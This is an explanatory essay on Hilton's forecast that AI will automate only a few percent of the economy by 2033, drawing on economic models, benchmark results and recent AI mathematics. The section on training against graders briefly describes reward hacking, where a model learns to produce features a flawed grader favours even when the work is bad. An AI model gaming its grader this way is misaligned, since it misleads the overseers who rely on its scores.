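# How much of the economy AI will automate by 2033 if AI does not speed up its own research

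## The question and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) automates paid work when it does that work in place of a person. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much of the economy's work AI will automate over the next decade. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) compares forecasts made in the three years after ChatGPT's launch. Their estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. Shenk argues that this range reflects disagreement about whether AI can learn work that has no clear measure of success, how much regulation, liability and inertia will slow its use, and whether AI can take over invention.

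In 2025 Jacob Hilton published a forecast that takes a side in the first of these disputes and deliberately leaves out AI research done by AI, the most explosive version of the last. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to make sure AI systems do what people intend. He mentions in a later essay, *The future of human mathematics* (2026), that he is a former set theorist and helped develop GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school maths problems for testing AI that was essentially obsolete by the end of 2023.

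The forecast, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), appeared on the web forum LessWrong in the second half of that year. In July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were weaker evidence than they looked, because that year's exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two. Hilton relied more on the longer trend than on the medals, as AI had struggled with grade-school arithmetic problems four years earlier.

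### What Hilton claimed

The central claim is that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI may be "vastly superhuman at formal domains including math" and still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs, with the world economy growing by less than 10% a year. In a formal domain, fixed rules determine whether an answer is right, as they do for a mathematical proof. Hilton would count an AI as vastly superhuman if it could take any mathematical problem that a human mathematician could have solved in about ten years and, within a couple of hours, return a proof or disproof that a computer can check.

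The growth ceiling of 10% a year is loose. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. At 10%, it would double in about seven. Hilton pointed out that AI could disrupt labour markets and dominate political discussion while growth stayed below 10%. He also thought the whole period might last only a few years.

The figure for 2033 comes further down in the post, where Hilton gives reasons to doubt that AI will by then be automating "more than a few percent of the economy". This is a stronger statement than the central claim, because AI might be worse than people at most white-collar jobs, taken whole, and still do a fifth of the tasks inside them. Hilton calls the central claim plausible but puts no probability on either statement, and he does not say how to measure a percentage of the economy.

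His reasons were:

- AI has improved more slowly at hard-to-check work, meaning work whose quality no cheap automatic test can judge, and its attempts at running a small business looked unimpressive next to its mathematics.
- Getting good at such work may require long-horizon feedback, which is information about success or failure that arrives only weeks, months or years later, and building the means to collect it could easily cause a lag of two to five years or more.
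- AI companies' revenues were around 0.01% of world output, and even if they grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the four after that, they would reach only about 1% by 2033.

Unlike the other two arguments, the revenue argument does not depend on assumptions about what AI can learn, so it is a rough outside check on them. Hilton granted that AI companies will not capture all the value they create, which is presumably why he took revenue of 1% of output to mean that "a few percent" of the economy would be automated.

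Superhuman mathematics would not automate much of the economy by itself. Hilton expected it to upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, and to matter for cryptography and for methods of proving software correct. But a shortage of proofs does not hold up research in most experimental sciences. One commenter objected that cheap proofs might create whole new industries. Engineers now build and test many things because that costs less than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. If mathematics were solved, the commenter argued, they might go through dozens of prototypes a day for $1,000, when each used to take six months and $50,000.

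Another commenter suggested protein structure prediction as a case of this kind. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cut months of work to hours, yet Shenk notes that drug approval times have not shortened. This is only one case, and AI-designed drugs are still in clinical trials, but so far it supports Hilton's view.

### Automation, augmentation and broad automation

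Automation is AI doing a task in place of a person, as when a chatbot settles a customer's refund and no clerk looks at it. Augmentation is AI helping a person who still does the task, as when a doctor asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses, then examines the patient and decides. A single job often contains both. When a translator starts from a machine's draft, AI has automated the drafting, but the translator still corrects the text and is responsible for it.

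Counting tasks makes more sense than counting jobs. The share automated is the part of the economy's paid work that AI does in place of people, weighted by the wages that work earned in a stated base year. A tool that makes every doctor a little faster can be worth a lot of money but add almost nothing to this share.

Broad automation means AI doing a large part of paid work across many occupations, not only in software or mathematics. Hilton set no threshold for it, but the 10% growth line suggests the scale he had in mind. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. On the most extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth rises to 15% a year. On the middle path, output rises by a total of 8% by 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. These are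 scenarios, not predictions, but they suggest that AI would have to do a large fraction of all office work before growth crossed Hilton's line.

### The case for faster automation

People who expect more than a few percent usually begin with AI agents, systems that take a goal and work through the steps on their own, using files, a web browser and other software much as an office worker would. An employer can use the same general-purpose agent for many different jobs, so nobody has to invent a new machine for each occupation. Practice on problems with checkable answers also seems to improve models at other tasks. OpenAI said that its Math Olympiad model was not built for the contest and relied on general-purpose techniques, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* called the most impressive thing about the result. People who expect more automation also cite the record revenue growth at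 AI companies and record investment in chips and data centres.

Hilton accepted part of this. He expected AI to keep improving at hard-to-check work, because some of what a model learns from text and from checkable problems carries over, but he expected that improvement to lag. He wrote that specialised mathematical ability transfers poorly even in people, and that machine-learning systems generally transfer worse than people do.

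A commenter on Hilton's post guessed that the Olympiad systems had learned to judge ordinary written proofs reliably, without first translating them into a language that a computer can check. If so, the same method might extend to software engineering and other work that is fairly easy to check, and AI would improve at that work as it improved at mathematics. The reply was that most tasks in the wider economy are harder to check. Firms will probably reshape many tasks to suit AI, but this may take longer than AI would need to catch up without it. A good deal therefore depends on what share of paid work resembles software engineering, which neither side estimated.

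### What the forecast leaves out

In the research feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. An AI system writes and runs experiments and suggests changes to how the next model learns, and that model then does the same work better. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round's gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. If they do, the result could be what people in the field call an intelligence explosion.

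Shenk describes the same logic for invention in general. Once machines do the research, the number of researchers depends on computing power rather than population, and the growth rate can climb year after year.

Hilton left out the loop of AI speeding up its own research because superhuman mathematics would surprise nobody in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and he wanted to show that it was plausible without one. He also set aside catastrophe and a coordinated slowdown. Either could prevent both superhuman mathematics and broad automation, so considering them would do little to show which comes first, and other people had already discussed them at length. He called what he was omitting "a very salient possibility on the relevant timescale". In the 2026 essay he went further, writing that it is unclear whether people will be able to remain in control of superhuman AI at all.

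If AI does not speed up its own research, Hilton expects steady progress with no built-in acceleration. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Some forecasters expect this length to grow faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton called it unreasonable to give such a curve more than about 5% weight based on the measurements. One of the forecasters replied that the case for the curve is mainly conceptual, and that the data so far barely distinguish it from exponential growth.

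The figure of a few percent therefore applies only if AI does not speed up its own research, and whether it will is a separate question. A commenter on the original post thought the figure might depend heavily on this condition. The commenter estimated that fully automating research engineering could make AI progress about three times faster, and that AI that is superhuman at tasks that are easy to check might get a good part of the way there. The commenter still agreed with Hilton's central claim.

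Sceptics about rapid change attach much the same condition to their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that treating AI as a "normal technology" is the right way to think about its effects unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (another name for the loop). He adds that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

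### Where the forecast starts in December 2026

The mathematical half of the forecast has held up well. AI systems have since solved long-standing research problems, and by mid-2026 Hilton thought he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. He now expects superhuman theorem proving before the end of the decade. He wrote the essay for mathematicians and does not revisit the few-percent figure in it.

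Agents can now work for days on a task with a clear specification. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a researcher at the start-up Resolution wrote a 112-page plan with the help of agents, then left an orchestrating agent to carry it out. In about a week, for an estimated $135,000, the agents turned a major theorem of geometry into about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable proof. The result is impressive, and Hilton expected AI to do well at exactly this kind of work.

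Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, holds an opinion that fits the forecast less well. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would choose the AI, "somewhat regretfully and sadly". Economic advice is white-collar work that no automatic test can grade. But this is one manager's judgement about a hypothetical choice, and Furman reports that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to his view.

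AI agents are still weak at work that involves dealing with many people over weeks. *Hurtling through 2026*, which revisits earlier predictions about agents, finds no sign that one can organise a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and expects poor reliability and judgement to be serious problems on such a project. An agent might manage a child's birthday party, but only with more setup and more spending on computing than most parents would want.

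In July 2026, Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors on the three scenarios.

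## How automated tasks translate into a share of the economy

"A few percent of the economy" can mean at least four things, and the same automation gives a different number for each. Suppose that drafting routine documents accounted for 5% of all working hours and 4% of all wages in 2024. By 2033, AI drafts all such documents at a hundredth of the old cost, and customers order ten times as many at the lower price.

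- Weighted by 2024 wages, AI has automated 4% of paid work.
- Weighted by hours, AI has automated 5%.
- AI's share of spending is only about 0.24%. Wages are roughly 60% of US national income, so drafting used to take 2.4% of all spending, and ten times as many documents at a hundredth of the price cost a tenth as much.
- GDP rises by roughly 2% if the people who did the drafting sit idle afterwards, and by roughly twice that if they all find other work.

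Hilton's argument from AI companies' revenues is about spending, his 10% ceiling is about GDP, and the word "automating" suggests tasks. Weighting tasks by wages is probably closest to the ordinary meaning of automating a share of the economy, since it counts work that employers used to pay people for. The wages have to come from a year before the automation, because nobody earns a wage for a task such as drafting once AI does it. Using 2033 wages would give automated tasks no weight, so the share automated would come out at zero.

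Hours are easier to collect, but researchers usually ask people how long they use AI, which counts augmentation as well as automation. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) cites research by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, who found that executives use AI for about 1.5 hours a week. That is nearly 4% of a 40-hour week, but AI may not have taken over any of their work. Nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity.

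### Why cheap work takes a smaller share of spending

Computers spread everywhere while their share of spending fell. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0% (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing has fallen even faster than its use has grown.

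When a task gets cheaper, its share of total spending can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch towards a task when its price falls relative to others. If the elasticity is 1, quantity rises in proportion to the fall in price, and spending stays the same. If it is 0.5, a hundredfold fall in price raises quantity only tenfold, so spending falls by nine-tenths, as with the documents above. If it is above 1, spending rises. Jones and Tonetti take the falling share of computers as evidence that the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

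Cheap computing has not replaced the other things an economy needs. Computing power became 100 million times cheaper after 1970, yet the US economy went on growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Someone told in 1970 how far the price would fall could reasonably have predicted mass obsolescence of workers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard operation in statistics. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

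AI companies' revenue measures what customers spend on AI, so it can stay small while AI takes over a lot of work. It can also overstate automation, because customers pay for AI that helps people do tasks without automating them.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate close to "a few percent" comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, uses a task-based model, in which an economy makes its output from many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The calculation covers ten years, to about 2034, nearly the same period as Hilton's.

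It starts from exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up in principle, whether or not anyone uses it for them. It then relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from the 1970s. For small changes, a cost saving on one task raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the saving times that task's share of GDP. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs of the 2024 version:

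1. About 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI.
2. Employers will find it profitable to use AI on about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks AI cuts labour costs by an average of 27%, which is worth about 1.2% of the total.
4. Labour is only part of what these tasks cost. The published result implies that it is about 57%, which brings the gain down to 0.71%.

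The 0.71% is the rise in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while many later tasks will depend on context and judgement. Hilton has a similar worry about hard-to-check work. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the published estimates as 1.1% to 1.6% more GDP over ten years, with productivity growing about 0.05% a year faster.

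The arithmetic is right, but 4.6% is the share of tasks that AI affects in any way, including those where it only helps a worker. The share automated would be lower, so the 4.6% is not directly comparable to Hilton's "few percent", although the two look similar. The 0.71% is not comparable to Hilton's figure at all, because it measures the gain to the economy rather than how much work moves from people to AI.

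### Which inputs have aged

The exposure figure was probably too low from the start. It rests on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could complete. Arnon returned to these categories in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a 2025 paper for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group. Eloundou and colleagues had, for convenience, given a score of 0.5 to the category of tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do 50% of the work, and left the category out. He also gave a weight of 75% to tasks of which AI could do 90% to 99%. Arnon includes the missing category at 70% and raises the other weight to 95%. This puts exposure at 40% of labour income, twice Acemoglu's figure. With no other change, Acemoglu's formula would then give 9.2% of tasks and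 a productivity gain of about 1.4%.

The ratings also predate agents that can work for days, although exposure does not depend on whether anyone uses AI. Arnon's figures by occupation range from 75.5% of tasks in office and administrative support to 8.9% in construction and 2.6% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. AI could do every task in only about 1% of jobs.

The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), which estimated what share of the visual tasks that AI could do would be worth automating. A firm that wants a camera to inspect its products may have to pay for a system built for that one job. General-purpose agents spread their development costs over millions of users, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage for office work. Arnon's Penn Wharton projection corrects one of Acemoglu's other inputs but keeps the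 23%.

Despite its age, the figure for the saving per task is still fairly consistent with trial results. Korinek and colleagues start their three scenarios in mid-2026 with productivity gains equivalent to cutting the cost of a task by 26% to 36%. They chose values far below the cut of about 80% implied by an earlier estimate, which was based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, because field trials had found much smaller gains.

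A fixed 27% also leaves out that savings grow as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their own professions, either with one of 13 language models or without one. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%. If that rate held for eight years, the time would roughly halve. Merali put these results into Acemoglu's framework and estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's 0.71%.

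People did every task in Merali's experiment with AI's help, so a 20% rise in productivity of this kind could come without any automation. Merali found that better models produced better work on their own, while the quality of work by people using them stayed flat. If that holds outside the experiment, firms will have a growing reason to let AI do the work alone. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the productivity gain was much smaller and not statistically significant, but participants had only ordinary chatbots with limited access to tools. AI agents have since become far better at such tasks.

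Much of the disagreement among economists who use the same formula comes from their choice of inputs. Cunningham reports that Aghion and Bunel, who read the research differently from Acemoglu, estimated an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones. Arnon notes that the Penn Wharton version omits changes in quality, new products, new kinds of work, and effects on innovation. These omissions are a strong objection to using the formula to forecast GDP. They are a weaker objection to using it to estimate the share automated, because a new product adds to output without taking over any work that people did in the base year.

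### The Penn Wharton projection

Arnon multiplies the 40% exposure by the borrowed 23% and estimates that AI will eventually affect just under 10% of GDP, rising to around 15% over two decades as the more exposed industries grow. Arnon assumes that labour cost savings start at 25%, the rough average of studies whose results run from about 10% to 55%, and rise to 40%. Arnon also models the pace of adoption, which Acemoglu did not do in detail, basing it on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after those technologies launched, 40% to 50% of workers were using them at work.

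Arnon projects that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7% higher by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new tasks for it. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the historical pattern would put adoption at about half by 2033. Half of just under 10% is about 5% of GDP affected, counting both automation and augmentation. This is a rough reading of the projection, but it is in the same range as Hilton's figure, which was derived separately. Both estimates assume that AI spreads no faster than past technologies, and Arnon notes that AI use at work in 2024 was already somewhat ahead of them.

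### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They weight tasks by what employers paid for them in 2024 and separate automation from augmentation, so multiplying three of their inputs gives the share automated: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the fraction of work on those tasks that firms do with AI, and the fraction of that work that AI does alone.

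For mid-2026 they estimate the first two factors at 14% and 10%. Multiplied together, these mean that firms use AI for about 1.4% of paid work. AI does between half and nine-tenths of that work on its own, depending on the scenario, so the share automated starts at roughly 1%. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude at work, with assistance counted as half, and the 10% is a judgement based on surveys of firms. Either figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

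| Path to 2030 | Paid work done with AI | Share automated | GDP above the path without AI | Growth in the year to January 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 4% | 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Middle | 12% | 9% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 27% | 32.4% | 15.4% |

On the middle path, AI automates more than "a few percent" of the economy three years before Hilton's date, but growth at that point is only about half his ceiling.

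Growth depends on how quickly the automated share rises as well as how high it gets. On the extreme path, the share rises from about 1% to 27% in three and a half years. If the same GDP gain took twenty years, it would add only about 1.4% a year. Research contributes very little in any scenario. Even on the extreme path, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and the model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. So growth could pass 10% without a research feedback loop, but only if firms adopted AI at unprecedented speed.

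The estimates depend on how quickly companies can build data centres and other capital. On the extreme path, the GDP gain falls to 21% if companies build capital slowly and rises to 43% if they can get as much as they want without changing the return on it. Korinek and colleagues also assume that AI takes over no physical work, which is largely why their projections stop in 2030. They asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it. The typical answers implied about the same GDP as the middle path.

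### Weak links

The small GDP gains in these estimates partly reflect an assumption that tasks are weak links, meaning that more of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with unlimited free paperwork still needs nurses. Jones and Tonetti write total output Y as a combination of the amounts yᵢ of each task. Leaving out the weights on individual tasks, their formula is

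Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to something simpler: output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/yᵢ. An unlimited supply of one task makes its term zero, but the other terms stay where they were and keep output finite.

If people do every task in an economy, with workers spread evenly, and the amount of each task is set to 1, output is also 1. If AI then does a share s of the tasks at no cost, the terms for those tasks fall to zero, so the average falls to 1−s and output rises to 1/(1−s). The people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task now has 1/(1−s) times as many workers, which multiplies output by 1/(1−s) again, bringing it to 1/(1−s)² times its original level.

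| Share automated | Output | Average extra growth over seven years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 6% higher | 0.9% a year |
| 5% | 11% higher | 1.5% a year |
| 10% | 23% higher | 3.1% a year |
| 28% | 93% higher | about 10% a year |
| 50% | four times as high | 22% a year |

Over the roughly seven years from the end of 2026 to 2033, growth of 10% a year corresponds to automating about 28% of all work if nothing else makes the economy grow. If ordinary growth continues at 3% a year, automating 21% is enough to reach 10%. Hilton's two thresholds are therefore far apart. If AI automated 15% of paid work by 2033, he would have been badly wrong about "a few percent", but total growth, including ordinary growth, would be about 8% a year, still within his ceiling.

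This example generously assumes that automated tasks cost nothing and that every displaced worker immediately finds equally productive work. It also ignores the buildings, machines and other capital that the remaining workers would need. On the extreme path, where AI automates 27% of paid work, the formula would give an 88% rise in output, compared with the 32% that Korinek and colleagues calculate. The formula exceeds their figures by about the same factor on the other two paths.

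Other assumptions raise the automated share needed for 10% growth. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which raises it from 28% to 37%. If displaced workers found nothing else to do, it would be 49% even at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work, in unlimited amounts and for free. They take cognitive work to be half of what people are paid for and a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3 and nobody moving to other work, GDP rises by 18%. In the example above, automating half of all work quadrupled output.

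The difference comes from whether displaced workers can move. When workers stay put, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), with s now measured as a share of GDP. When people do all the work and can move freely, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). At an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, the first exponent is about 0.43 and the second about 1.43. A GDP forecast therefore needs an assumption about where displaced workers go, even if everyone agrees on how much work AI will take over.

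### What past automation suggests

People have long handed work to machines without growth of this kind. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 72% of the tasks in American business in 2000 and 81% in 2023, a period of unremarkable growth. At that pace, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, or roughly 11% in seven years.

Their reason is that a firm normally switches to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. The example of free AI assumes the full saving on the first day. Over long periods the gains are large. They estimate that the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had taken on no new tasks after that year.

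"A few percent" by 2033 looks rather low compared with the historical rate. If AI automates 3% of paid work by then, that will be less than ordinary mechanisation seems to have automated in a typical seven years. But the estimate of that rate is shaky. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over, a step they call "heroic". The estimate also weights tasks equally rather than by wages. Halving the rate would lower the seven-year figure to about 6%, which is still at the upper end of what "a few percent" could mean.

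Jones and Tonetti also project future growth, with automation speeding up research in general. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% around 2040. Even in this second projection, growth in 2033 is below Hilton's ceiling.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to their views on weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. The formula is compatible with that forecast, since cheaply automating a large enough share of tasks produces rapid growth at any elasticity.

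Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, and that at 1 or higher, unlimited free output of a single task would make total output infinite. The falling share of income that goes to computers is a good reason to reject values that high for the whole economy, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between 0.3 and 0.5. That evidence also comes from machines that could do only a narrow range of what people do.

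## Why AI improves faster on work that is easy to check

How much wider that range becomes by 2033 depends partly on how companies train their models. A language model starts by learning to predict text that people have written. Companies then put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. With mathematics problems, a typical round goes like this:

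1. The model writes a batch of solutions to one problem, say 16.
2. A checker scores each solution, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training changes the model so that solutions scoring above the batch's average become more likely and solutions scoring below it become less likely.

In a common version of the method, the push on solution i is proportional to rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the batch's average score. If 2 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.125, so each right solution gets a push of +0.875 and each wrong one a push of −0.125. If all 16 are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 are right. Companies therefore need problems at every level of difficulty and a checker that can score millions of attempts.

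Mathematics and software have automatic checkers. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. It costs very little to run and almost never accepts an invalid proof. Programmers write test suites that run code and compare its output with the right answer, though code that passes can still contain mistakes. Most office work has no equivalent. No program can reliably check whether a marketing plan is good or a house design suits the family who will live in it.

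A company could use people or another AI model as graders, but a grader's mistakes do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose a model does a hard task properly in 1% of its attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 good ones and about 50 bad ones pass, so five-sixths of the work that training reinforces is bad. Graders also make systematic mistakes. If a grader favors confident prose or attractive pictures, attempts with those features score well even when the work is bad, and the model learns to produce more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

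Checkers also help after training, when people use the model. If a model finds a valid proof in 1% of independent attempts, 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will pick it out. Someone would have to read through 500 business plans to find the good ones if the model wrote a good plan 1% of the time. A commenter on Hilton's post added that a failed proof does no harm, so the model can try again, but that failure is harmless in very few real-world uses.

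### Hilton's inference and the reply

Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI for board games and video games, where play is easy to score automatically. He thought mathematics would go the same way once developers had enough computing power and could automatically generate varied problems of graded difficulty and reliably translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal language that a program could check. Problems with known human solutions would not be enough, because a model can only surpass people if something can score solutions that people could not have produced.

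Software falls in between because its specifications are only partly formal. Hilton's impression was that AI had improved at coding about as fast as at mathematics, or slightly slower, and that most of the improvement came from tasks that are easy to test. He expected other fields to lag more the harder their results are to check.

One commenter guessed that the 2025 Olympiad systems could judge ordinary written proofs, and thought this ability might keep improving as the models do. Human mathematicians have mostly advanced by checking each other's informal proofs, and the commenter saw no strong reason why AI could not do the same. The possible transfer to software engineering depends on whether it can.

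Hilton agreed that formal translation had not driven the Olympiad results, but guessed that those systems still depended on known answers during training, such as a number or a reference solution. Nobody has such answers for problems beyond human reach. He accepted that informal checking could work in principle, since it works for people. But he considered machine learning less robust than people by default, and AI already better than most mathematicians at using formal proof systems. He said he was not confident about this. They disagree about whether an AI grader stays reliable as the work it grades gets better, which people have since tested on freelance projects.

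Another commenter made a stronger claim about transfer, that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The claim is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic under which a proof and a program are, in a precise sense, the same kind of object. The claim may be true for programs with an exact specification, but a large part of a programmer's job is finding out what the specification should be.

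The record so far favours weaker transfer. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks down scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics at its release, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. Some of this probably reflects what each company chose to train for, but that choice would matter less if mathematical skill transferred freely.

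### Mathematics since the forecast

Hilton thought vastly superhuman mathematics was a serious possibility within four to eight years, so in 2029 at the earliest. He defined it as AI solving in a couple of hours problems that would take a mathematician about ten years. By the autumn of 2026, AI was already solving problems at least that hard.

The Yang–Mills result is well past the required difficulty. Yang–Mills theory describes the forces inside the atomic nucleus, and making it mathematically rigorous is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's AI-made proof does this for the theory in four dimensions. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the formal version, written in Lean, in November, while the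 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. In ordinary mathematics, the written proof comes first and a formal version follows years later, if at all.

A result in quantum computing gives a better idea of speed. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proves a conjecture from 2008 by its third day of work. The eighteen years it stayed open suggest that it was roughly as hard as a problem that would take one mathematician ten years, although people may have left it alone for long stretches. Three days is about 36 times as long as Hilton's couple of hours, but the difference probably wouldn't matter to anyone who wanted the proof.

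Anthropic also produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Mathematicians have known the theorem to be true since the 1990s, so this was a long and difficult translation from ordinary mathematics into formal language rather than a discovery. Such translation is one of the two ingredients on Hilton's list.

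Hilton's definition also requires the AI to succeed on any such problem, and a list of successes cannot show this because it leaves out the failures. Reliability is very high on shorter problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by research mathematicians with answers that a program can check. In December 2026, AI probably still falls somewhat short of the definition, read strictly. A commenter on Hilton's post had offered to bet, at a probability of at least 50%, that there would be superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026. That forecast now looks much better than most people would have thought at the time.

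Skill at advanced mathematics does not guarantee competence elsewhere. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a newsletter post from August 2026, describes Anthropic's Fable failing a simple question that Google's Gemini got right. A few weeks earlier, Fable had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The post attributes the failure to randomness and unreliability. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why success in mathematics is poor evidence of ability at office work.

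### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The fields include architecture, animation, data analysis and game development.

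Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can do whole freelance projects. The organisers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept those that were complete and of professional quality. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work that the professional delivered. The professionals took 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. The agent gets only the brief and the input files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. Evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

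The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3%. Early reports gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5 because they left out some projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed every missing project. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model.

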